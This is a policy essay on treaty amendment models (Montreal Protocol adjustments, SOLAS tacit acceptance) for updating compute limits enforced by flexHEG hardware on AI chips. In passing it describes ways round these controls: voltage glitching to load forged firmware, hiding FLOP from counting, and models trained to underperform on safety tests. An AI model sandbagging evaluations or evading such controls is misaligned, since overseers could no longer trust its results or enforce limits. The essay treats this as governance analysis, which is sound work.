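# Updating chip-enforced AI rules: what treaty adjustment, tacit acceptance and notified differences offer as models

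## Treaty annexes and chips that enforce rules

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Signing a treaty usually commits a state to little. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after its legislature has approved the text. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree first. Every treaty also has conditions for its entry into force, the date from which it binds the states that have ratified it. Most treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, and a few require ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because all 44 states that it lists must ratify it, and several have not.

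Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment does not bind a party that has not agreed to it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This default protects states from obligations they never accepted. But it is slow and can leave some parties under the old rule and others under the new one, which is awkward for a number that everyone expects to change.

Drafters therefore often divide a treaty into a main text, which holds the basic obligations and sets up the institutions, and a technical annex, which holds the detailed standards, lists or numbers. The annex is normally as binding as the main text but can have an easier amendment procedure. In CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the articles set the trade restrictions and the appendices list the species. A two-thirds vote can add a species to the main lists, and the change takes effect after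 90 days for every party that has not entered a reservation. Legislatures approve the framework and the procedure once, and officials then keep the lists current, so a state can be bound by an entry on which its legislature never voted.

Three existing procedures do more than most to spare states a new ratification when rules change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the parties can adopt an adjustment, a decision that changes control levels or dates for substances already covered and binds every party. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopts common standards and lets a state file a notified difference, a notice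 that its own rules differ from a standard. Under the traditional alternative, express acceptance, a change binds a state only after it agrees.

An international agreement on advanced AI would need technical annexes too, and they would probably have to be updated often. Developers train large AI models on specialised chips, and the amount of training is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. A compute limit forbids or restricts training above a stated number of FLOP. States could enforce such a limit with inspectors and paperwork, but some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce it.

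### How a flexHEG device would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops an idea of the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the instructions and data going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets stored inside. It could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip.

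A compute limit shows how the parts work together. A large training run is spread over thousands of chips, so each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many FLOP went into it. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, the combined receipt shows X + Y + Z, counting each operation only once. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would push the total over the limit. For an outside inspector, the receipts can be reduced to a single statement that the model took fewer than L FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

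The limit would be one entry in a ruleset, the updatable set of rules that the guarantee processor enforces. New rulesets would arrive as updates to the device's firmware, the low-level code that runs it. Digital signatures are meant to stop an owner who dislikes the limit from installing firmware without it.

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a file, a computer calculates a third number, the signature, from the private key and the file's contents. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. With long enough keys, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A chip that stores a public key can therefore recognise an authorised file without containing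 anything that would help its owner forge one.

In *Part II*, the technical volume of the flexHEG series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) specify that a device should accept an update if and only if enough members of a pre-specified group of stakeholders have authorised it. The group could be anything from the chip's owner to a set of states, and different kinds of update could need different signatures. They also describe rollback protection, which some devices already have. The chip stores a version number and rejects older firmware, so an owner cannot return to a looser ruleset that once had valid signatures.

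Signatures keep out unauthorised rules but don't make an owner install authorised ones, so Petrie and colleagues rely on expiry. A device might, for example, need a new update every three months and stop working without it. A gentler version would drop the chip to a restrictive baseline ruleset, under which it could still run small jobs or computations that the authorities have approved as safe.

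As a further safeguard, the ruleset in Dalrymple's original design would have restricted what later rulesets could contain, so that no future majority could, for example, add a duty to report private data. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least on early devices, because someone would have to define notions like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to check them. Without this restriction, whoever controls enough signing keys can change any rule in the ruleset. Any limit on that power has to come from the number of signatures required or from the law governing when key holders may sign.

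A rule change would thus take effect in law when the treaty's procedure is complete and in hardware when a signed file reaches the chips, and nothing in the technology ensures that these happen at the same time.

### What exists in 2026

The full device is still a design. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and classed flexHEG verification, on-chip FLOP counting and built-in off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari rated schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start lower still, as speculative. Petrie and Aarne do mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use from outside and does not control what the chip computes.

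Some of the technology needed for chip-enforced rules already exists. Ansari describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, checks the signature on its firmware at startup using keys fused into the chip at the factory. But manufacturers control which firmware existing chips of this kind accept, and a determined owner may be able to bypass the check. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, causing chips without protection against this attack to accept forged firmware.

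Replacing old hardware would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for frontier AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work in earnest. Retrofitted parts or new firmware would be quicker but less secure. During the changeover, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none, so even a perfect ruleset would at first cover only part of the world's computing power.

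Chips that report on themselves are much closer to being used than chips that block forbidden work. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that regulators could verify the location of AI chips at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", though with significant shortcomings. The favoured method sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. To combat smuggling, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The US Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips, was still a bill that month, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The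 chip industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who co-sponsors it said that Nvidia had privately told him the opposite.

All of these measures serve one country's export controls, and none of them counts FLOP or stops a training run. Blocking also faces opposition. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Ansari rates remote disablement as technically a research problem and politically speculative, because many states would not accept foreign control of the switch.

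FlexHEG devices could be configured either to report a computation that breaks a rule or to block it. With reporting alone, a state could still run the computation, and the other states would then decide how to respond. Petrie and colleagues prefer to keep both options open. They sketch a compromise in which owners voluntarily lock their chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and other parties can verify the lock.

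### What would need updating

Compute limits are the clearest example of a rule that needs updating. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties on its developer. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold meant to cover only the largest models soon covers many more. Researchers have already recommended raising the European figure to 10²⁶. The Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability, so a limit meant to keep that capability out of reach has to come down over time. Parties could therefore agree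 that 10²⁵ is out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

Lists of permitted workloads would change with every important model release. One entry might allow chips to run a particular model as long as its safeguards are switched on. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may be discovered long after its release, so the parties would want a way to remove entries as well as add them. Removing entries is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that some approvals be irrevocable, to protect chip owners from whoever writes the rules.

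Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the flexHEG series' volume on international uses, expect states to continuously monitor and renegotiate the thresholds that define a covered chip or cluster. The United States revised its export-control definition of advanced AI chips in October 2023, a year after introducing the controls, and the new version seems to have covered the relevant chips, according to Aarne and Petrie. Signature schemes can do little to enforce such a definition. A firmware update changes the behaviour of chips that already contain a guarantee processor, but it cannot stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without one, so the definition would depend entirely on what states had agreed to do.

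The ruleset could include required safety tests. A guarantee processor might require an automated test at regular intervals during training and halt the run if the model scored above a set level on, for example, dangerous cyber skills. But developers can train models to underperform on a test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Tests would also need replacing as they leaked or stopped measuring what they were meant to.

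Security fixes are the most urgent updates. Suppose a developer found a way to pass off the results of earlier computation as ordinary training data, so that the FLOP used to produce them were not counted. The fix should reach every chip before other developers copied the trick, possibly within days. Because the fix would ship in the same firmware as the ruleset, a dispute over an unrelated rule might delay it, unless the two kinds of update needed different signatures.

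There is little agreement even on the starting values. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways of verifying them, and only four gave a number. The lowest limit is in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The second lowest is in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) for a global "pause button" for compute, and the two highest are in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

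| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for training, a thousand of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a million reach 10²⁷. The lower limit would prohibit training runs that European law now allows without the extra duties. It would also be harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, but that the cooling equipment of a site with a thousand looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. Scher and colleagues would also extend monitoring to clusters of just 16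 H100s.

The proposals also differ in what they limit. Miotti and colleagues add a cap on processing speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, Aguirre adds one of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished model. States that signed any of these agreements would be adopting first guesses, and the right numbers may change tenfold within two years. They would therefore have to settle at the outset who may change each limit, how fast, and who may refuse the change.

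## The case for binding majority decisions: the Montreal Protocol

Of the three procedures, the Montreal Protocol's gives a single state the least room to refuse a change. The parties change the limits together, and a change usually binds all of them within ten months of its adoption. A party that objects can avoid it only by withdrawing from the treaty. The limits are structured much like a compute limit. Each one caps how much of a chemical a country may produce or consume in a year, usually as a percentage of the country's level in a base year. The cap decreases on set dates, often to zero.

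### How the parties make an adjustment

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the procedure, which starts with a review of the evidence. Article 6 requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that they convene beforehand. Three panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. The *Ozone Timeline*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, dates the first panel reports to 1989. The panels only advise, so the parties can choose a different number from the one the findings suggest, although an adjustment typically opens by stating that the parties are acting on the basis of the panels' assessments.

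The panels also help check whether the controls are working. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because the amount in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked the scientific panel for further analysis.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) sets out the remaining steps. The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus, which in treaty practice means that nobody formally objects. They may vote only as a last resort. An adjustment then needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and that majority must also meet a condition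 on which parties it includes. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, circulates the decision. Six months later it enters into force for every party, including those that voted against it, unless the decision sets another date. No party has to ratify the adjustment. However, a US appeals court ruled in 2006 that decisions of another kind under the Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce.

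In 1987, the further condition was that the parties in the majority had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few heavy consumers could therefore block a change together, while most developing countries, which used little, had almost no weight. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), the two-thirds majority must now instead include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other parties that vote. For this purpose, a developing country is one whose annual consumption of the original controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person.

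The new condition matters because about three quarters of today's 198 parties are developing countries in this sense. If all 198 voted, with about 147 in that group and 51 outside it, an adjustment would need 132 votes, and the developing countries could cast all of them. Under the new condition, at least 26 of the other 51 must also agree. Either group can therefore block a change, but no single country can, including the United States, which has one vote among the 51.

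The parties could not change the voting rule by adjustment, so they had to amend the protocol. The London Amendment entered into force in August 1992 but applied only to the parties that had ratified it, 65 of them by the end of July 1993. The old wording remained in force for the others, the last of which did not ratify until 2014. If the parties had held a vote while both wordings were in force, they would first have had to work out which condition applied.

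### Adjustment and amendment

An adjustment can change levels and dates, and it can also correct a listed substance's ozone-depleting potential, the factor that determines how much each tonne of it counts. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which can be adopted by a two-thirds vote. DeSombre explains in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* that an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it and states that join the Protocol after it has taken effect.

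The 1993 handbook shows how adjustments and amendments affect a treaty's text differently. Where the parties had made an adjustment, the editors replaced the old text with the new. For amendments, they used bold type for the London text, italics for the 1992 Copenhagen text, square brackets for wording that had lapsed only for some parties, and braces for changes to earlier changes. A reader had to know which amendments a country had ratified to know which rules applied to it.

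The two procedures also work in sequence. In 1990 the London Amendment brought a group of less common chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under control and set their end date at 2000. Two years later, the parties moved that date to 1996 by adjustment, which required no new ratifications because the amendment had already listed the chemicals. The new date did not apply to parties that had never ratified the amendment.

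The Kigali Amendment shows how long the slower route can take. It extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiation, which ended on 15 October 2016. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, once 20 parties had ratified it. The United States ratified it in 2022. By November 2026, 176 of 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026), and the 22 that had not included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine.

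Requiring each country to ratify the amendment has limited participation more than results. The parties that have ratified hold over 92 per cent of the world's population, and the Secretariat reports that global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Incomplete participation may be tolerable for HFCs, since a small country that keeps using them adds only a little to a large total. It is a more serious problem for a compute limit if one country outside it has enough chips for a prohibited training run.

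In an AI treaty on this model, lowering a compute limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would be an adjustment. Adding a cap on processing speed, or a duty to report what each chip is running, would be an amendment. Some changes would be harder to classify, such as a new definition of which chips the treaty covers. Since the hardware cannot check whether a change is an adjustment or an amendment, the key holders would have to refuse to sign any ruleset that contained an unratified amendment.

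### The record since 1990

The Secretariat's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, contains seven rounds.

| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | CFCs to end by 2000, where the 1987 text only halved them |
| Copenhagen | 23–25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | CFCs to end by 1996 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, to end by 2010 in industrialised countries |
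| Montreal | 15–17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 there and by 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing | 29 November–3 December 1999 | June 2000 or later | Limits on production to supply developing countries |
| Montreal | 17–21 September 2007 | 2008 | Faster end to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) |
| Quito | 5–9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | More permitted uses of HCFCs |

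In the five rounds with exact dates, the adjustments entered into force 224 to 301 days after the meeting ended. The London dates come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), part of a US government compendium of treaties. The Secretariat's timeline gives only the year for the 2007 round and omits the Beijing round's entry into force, which the six-month rule puts at June 2000 at the earliest.

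The adjustments adopted in Vienna in 1995 took 242 days to enter into force, and a quarter of that time went on paperwork before the six-month waiting period began. The parties adopted them on 7 December 1995, but the Secretary-General's notice, printed with the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), is dated 5 February 1996, 60 days later. The six months ran from that notice, so the adjustments entered into force on 5 August 1996. Proposals also had to reach the parties six months before the meeting, so about 14 months separated the last possible proposal from a binding rule. One correction, to the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, had to wait until 1 January 1997 because the parties had chosen that date, though they could also use that freedom to choose an earlier one.

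In 1997 the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments bound all parties from 5 June 1998. The amendment entered into force 17 months later, in November 1999, and only for parties that had ratified it. A header on the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) lists the adjustments as not in force for the United States, which seems to conflict with Article 2(9). The header probably refers to the amendment in the same notice, which the US Senate had not yet approved.

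The 2007 round shows how much an adjustment can change. HCFCs were stopgap coolants that damaged the ozone layer less than CFCs. Under the 1995 schedule, developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level and could stay at that level until 2040, when consumption had to end. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* moved the freeze to 2013, at the average of 2009 and 2010 levels. It then required cuts of 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and an end to consumption in 2030 apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Industrialised countries already had a stricter schedule, and the main change for them was that the cut due by 2010 rose from 65 to 75 per cent. Developing countries thus gave up a decade or more of permitted use in their growing cooling industries, and no government had to ratify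 the change.

Adjustments can also loosen the rules. In 2018, the parties allowed small amounts of HCFCs for servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns (Ozone Secretariat, text of the 2018 adjustments). An AI treaty would need this flexibility too, for example to raise a limit that had begun to apply to harmless models.

As far as the published record shows, the parties have never used the two-thirds vote to adopt an adjustment. The texts contain no vote counts, and in 2007 all 191 parties at the time agreed by consensus. The possibility of a vote may make consensus easier, because a party that expects to lose gains more by bargaining for concessions than by holding out. The parties may also never have pressed a change that a major power firmly opposed. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.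 Nearly every state has accepted a treaty under which it could be outvoted, but no major power has yet had to accept an adjustment after losing a vote on it.

### The case for adjusting compute limits in the same way

DeSombre, a political scientist, calls binding adjustments a "radical move" that avoids some of the main difficulties of changing treaty obligations. The case for binding adjustments is in some respects stronger for compute limits than it was for ozone.

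A compute limit works only if it is nearly the same everywhere. If most states lowered their limit to 10²⁴ FLOP and one stayed at 10²⁷, developers would have a reason to move their largest training runs there. Limits would differ like this for years if states ratified an amendment one by one. The editors of the handbook could print several versions of a rule on one page, but a chip enforces one ruleset at a time, so the approvers would have to maintain a separate ruleset for each combination of ratified amendments. Chips that crossed a border might need to switch rulesets. An adjustment sets one limit and one date, so engineers can prepare a single update in advance.

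The Montreal Protocol's other attraction as a model is its scientific review. DeSombre points out that governments negotiated the protocol before anyone had observed damage from the chemicals. They could accept modest first cuts because they could revise them as evidence came in. AI negotiators are in a similar position, with first guesses at a limit that differ by a factor of a thousand. A standing panel could report on how much compute a dangerous capability currently requires. If proposed limits had to be tied to the panel's findings, it would be harder for a state to propose a number that merely suited its own companies.

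An AI panel, however, would have worse evidence. Scientists can measure the chemicals in the atmosphere without any government's cooperation, which is how they found the discrepancy over HFC-23. There is no comparable way to measure the dangers of an unreleased model, so the panel would depend on developers for access and on safety tests that a model might be trained to fail. Its findings could still give the parties a common starting point, but the parties would have more room to dispute them.

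Binding everyone also deals with holdouts. Under express acceptance, a state can delay its consent to extract a concession, or to benefit from the looser rule while others follow the stricter one. Under Article 2(9), a state gains nothing by delaying once a sufficient majority exists. A state that fears being the only one to restrain itself may find a stricter limit easier to support if it knows the limit will bind its rivals on the same day.

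### Money, grace periods and substitutes

Critics of the analogy can reply that the parties agreed so readily because the treaty kept their costs low. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. The amendment states that these countries' compliance "will depend upon" effective funding and transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because the support has fallen short may notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the matter. In the 2007 adjustment, the parties likewise accepted the faster schedule on the understanding that funding would be "stable and sufficient".

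Developing countries also received more time. The London Amendment let them delay compliance by ten years. Under the Kigali Amendment, some of them start their controls only in 2028, nine years after the industrialised countries.

Industry also found other chemicals to use. DeSombre argues that ozone was in some ways an easy problem because the scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in comparable cases, the chemicals were specific and had limited uses, and replacing them could be made profitable for companies in the countries most responsible. According to the Secretariat, substitutes for many uses of HFCs already existed in 2016.

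None of this transfers easily to AI. The richest states would have the most to lose from a lower compute limit, and a fund could hardly compensate them for losing a military or economic lead. Grace periods are also riskier. A country that used CFCs for ten extra years added gradually to a global total, whereas a state with a ten-year exemption from a compute limit could train the model that the limit was meant to prevent. Substitutes may even weaken the limit. A refrigerator with a harmless coolant keeps food cold without damaging the ozone layer, but a better algorithm may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

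Defenders of the analogy can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that the ozone problem looks easy only in hindsight. DeSombre writes that when negotiations began, no substitute was readily apparent, governments expected any replacement to be expensive, and industry resisted. The change cost far less than many had predicted, partly because the treaty gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. When the Protocol had 170 parties, DeSombre still considered it an open question whether large developing countries would give up the chemicals. According to the Secretariat's timeline, all parties had phased out CFCs and halons by 2010.

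Negotiators also chose to offer the money and the grace periods, and they backed them with a penalty. The Protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, and the London Amendment extended the ban to trade in a given chemical with parties that had not accepted the controls on it. An AI treaty could offer its own inducements, such as access to advanced chips or to models the parties had approved as safe, and deny them to states that stayed out. Grace periods might matter less than they did for ozone, because a country with few chips could expand for years before coming near a limit on individual training runs.

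The Fund is under more strain than its reputation suggests. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reported that the Protocol's technology and economics panel estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties settled on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money. The Secretariat calls the support "continued and adequate", but it is 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. If developing countries keep to their schedules anyway, the objection that consensus depends on generous funding will look weaker.

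The answer works best for states with few chips, which, like the developing countries of the 1990s, have little to give up and something to gain. It works much less well for the United States and China, which could not easily be paid to accept a limit and might fear losing a vote on one. Negotiators could partly address that fear by reviving the discarded 1987 condition, this time requiring the majority to hold at least half of the parties' AI compute. The result would still bind every party, but the condition would give a veto to a state with more than half of the compute and leave a smaller rival without one.

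## The case for tacit acceptance with a right to object: the IMO's SOLAS convention

A party that loses a vote on a Montreal adjustment must apply it or leave the treaty. Under the tacit acceptance procedure in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a party can stay out of a change by objecting in writing before a deadline. SOLAS sets minimum standards for how merchant ships are built, equipped and operated. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, reports that it has more than 167 member states, which register about 99 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.

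### The amendments that never took effect

Governments adopted tacit acceptance because the previous procedure had failed. Under Article IX of the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment entered into force twelve months after two thirds of the parties had accepted it, including two thirds of the governments on the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. The i-law database's entry *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* lists seven sets of amendments from 1966 to 1973, none of which entered into force.

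The two-thirds threshold for amendments was part of the problem. The 1960 convention needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, seven of them from countries with large fleets. Once it had 23 parties, an amendment needed 16 acceptances, more than the convention itself had needed, and the number rose as more states joined. The IMO's own account, *Conventions*, attributes the long delays to this requirement.

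Opposition to the amendments probably mattered much less. Article IX let a party declare that it did not accept an amendment, so a government that disliked a change could stay out without holding up the others. Governments also put all the stalled amendments into a new convention in 1974, which suggests they had few objections to the content. That convention entered into force on 25 May 1980, 14 years after the first of the amendments. In *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, Marciniak (2022), a Polish foreign ministry official writing in a personal capacity, attributes the failure to slow national procedures combined with the rising threshold.

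IMO committees worked on a replacement in 1972 and 1973. According to Marciniak, the participants broadly agreed that silence should not be enough to change a convention's basic articles, and some thought that certain technical changes should also require express acceptance. Representation was also a problem, because only some IMO members could sit on the Maritime Safety Committee at the time. The 1974 convention dealt with this by giving every party a seat and a vote when the committee considers SOLAS amendments. Article VIII calls this the "expanded" committee.

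### How Article VIII works

i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* reproduces the procedure in full. A party sends its proposal to the IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before the expanded committee considers it. At least a third of the parties must be present for the vote, and two thirds of those present and voting must approve.

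The Secretary-General then sends the adopted amendment to all parties, and an acceptance period begins, which is two years by default. The committee can set a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds vote when it adopts the amendment. Unless enough parties object, the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends, and it enters into force six months later.

An amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object within the acceptance period, or if the objecting parties' combined merchant fleets make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure based on ships' internal volume. The second test protects states with large shipping registers, which could otherwise be outnumbered by states with hardly any ships.

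SOLAS has 167 parties, so 56 objections meet the first test. Under the 1960 rule, 56 parties could also have blocked an amendment, but simply by doing nothing, because the remaining 111 would have fallen one short of two thirds. The 1974 rule requires each of them to send a written objection. Adopting an amendment can take fewer states than blocking it. If only 56 parties attended and all of them voted, 38 votes would be enough to adopt an amendment, and 55 objections from states with small fleets would not block it.

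SOLAS requires express rather than tacit acceptance for amendments to its articles and to Chapter I of the annex, which deals mainly with surveys and certificates. Two thirds of the parties must accept such an amendment, and it then binds only those that have accepted it. This rule also covers Article VIII, which contains the right to object, so a party cannot lose that right under the committee procedure by staying silent. An AI treaty with the same division could let compute limits change by tacit acceptance while requiring express acceptance for any change to inspectors' powers.

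Article VIII also limits new rules on a ship's structure to ships whose construction begins after the rules enter into force, unless the amendment says otherwise. An AI treaty could likewise apply new hardware requirements only to new chips, while applying new rulesets to flexHEG chips already in use.

### Blocking, objecting and asking for time

Article VIII gives parties three powers, which are easy to confuse because two of them use the same letter. A recent amendment shows how they differ. On 23 May 2024 the expanded committee added ventilation systems to the list of lifeboat items that must be examined every year. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026), a paper in the British government's treaty series, contains the text. The committee set 1 July 2025 as the date of acceptance, and the amendment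 entered into force on 1 January 2026.

| Power | Deadline for this amendment | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective block | Before 1 July 2025 | The amendment fails for every party | Permanent |
| Individual objection | Before 1 July 2025 | The amendment does not bind the objecting party | Until that party withdraws the objection |
| Temporary exemption | Before 1 January 2026 | The party may delay applying the amendment | Up to one year, here until 1 January 2027 |

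A government that objects uses the first two powers at once. Its objection counts towards the blocking total, and if the total falls short, the amendment still does not bind that government. The temporary exemption needs a separate notice, which a government can give even after the time for objections has passed. The committee can allow exemptions of more than a year, but only by a two-thirds vote when it adopts the amendment.

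The choice between objecting and taking an exemption affects how a state's ships are treated abroad. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet SOLAS standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. Under Article VIII(d), parties that have accepted an amendment may disregard an objecting state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers, but they must still honour those of a state that has only taken a temporary exemption. An objector's ships therefore risk extra inspections and delays in foreign ports. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, France declared when it joined that the provision on objectors was contrary to international law and that it would not recognise the provision's use against French ships.

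### The record of objections

Using the IMO's register, Marciniak counts 181 amendments to SOLAS by 2022 and describes tacit acceptance as the usual way of making them. The first set under the 1974 convention, adopted in 1981, entered into force on 1 September 1984. According to the IMO, amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. Marciniak also reports that objections from a third of the parties have never blocked an amendment to an IMO convention, and considers this very unlikely to happen.

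Individual objections are rare too, though Marciniak gives no total. The list of SOLAS amendments in i-law covers more than 50 sets adopted between 1981 and 2018 and shows one objection, which the United Kingdom made in December 1993 to a 1992 amendment. It also shows that one set entered into force a year later for Egypt than for other parties, and that Panama had a one-year exemption from a single regulation. The list is incomplete, since Marciniak mentions that Norway objected to a 2004 amendment and the list omits this.

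Most of the objections Marciniak describes come from states that need more time. Finland objects regularly because its domestic approval procedure takes longer than the acceptance period, and it withdraws each objection once the procedure is complete. Norway has occasionally done the same. Objections to the substance of an amendment are very rare, and Marciniak's two examples, from Malta and Tunisia, concern IMO treaties other than SOLAS.

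The United States has sometimes declared that a particular amendment will bind it only after its express approval. Marciniak gives examples from the IMO's conventions on pollution and collisions. Article VIII of SOLAS does not provide for such declarations, but Costa Rica made a broader one when it joined SOLAS, stating that every amendment would require its express consent. Marciniak warns that if many states did this, the problems of the 1960s would return.

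Many of the rules made through this procedure are uncontroversial. The British paper contains 17 resolutions that took effect on 1 January 2026, though some fall under other treaties or are guidelines. One requires heat detectors to go off between 54°C and 78°C when the temperature rises slowly, with exceptions for hot spaces such as saunas. Others ban firefighting products containing PFOS, a toxic and long-lasting chemical. Polski Rejestr Statków's *Upcoming IMO requirements entering into force in 2026* (2025) explains that new ships had to comply with the ban from delivery and existing ships at their first survey after it took effect. Ships must now report containers lost at sea, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*.

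The lack of blocked amendments to rules like these is only weak evidence of how states would treat a compute limit that could affect their military position. Serious opposition also tends to appear before the acceptance period begins, because an amendment must first win two thirds of the votes in committee. The dispute over shipping emissions rules, for instance, has been about whether to adopt them at all. Amendments may therefore go unblocked because the committee rarely adopts anything that a third of the parties would reject.

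### The case for using tacit acceptance for AI rules

Most parties to a global AI treaty would have no data centre large enough for a prohibited training run. They would have little reason to oppose a new compute limit, but also little reason to put it ahead of other legislation. If the treaty required express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, their inaction could delay a change that the states with the most chips had already agreed on. Tacit acceptance removes this obstacle and still lets any party refuse the change.

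The right to object could make the treaty easier to join. A government could tell its legislature that it could refuse each new limit individually, which would not be true of adjustments under a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol. Marciniak similarly argues that tacit acceptance respects state consent, because a state agrees to the procedure for accepting changes when it joins the treaty and remains free to examine each change and object.

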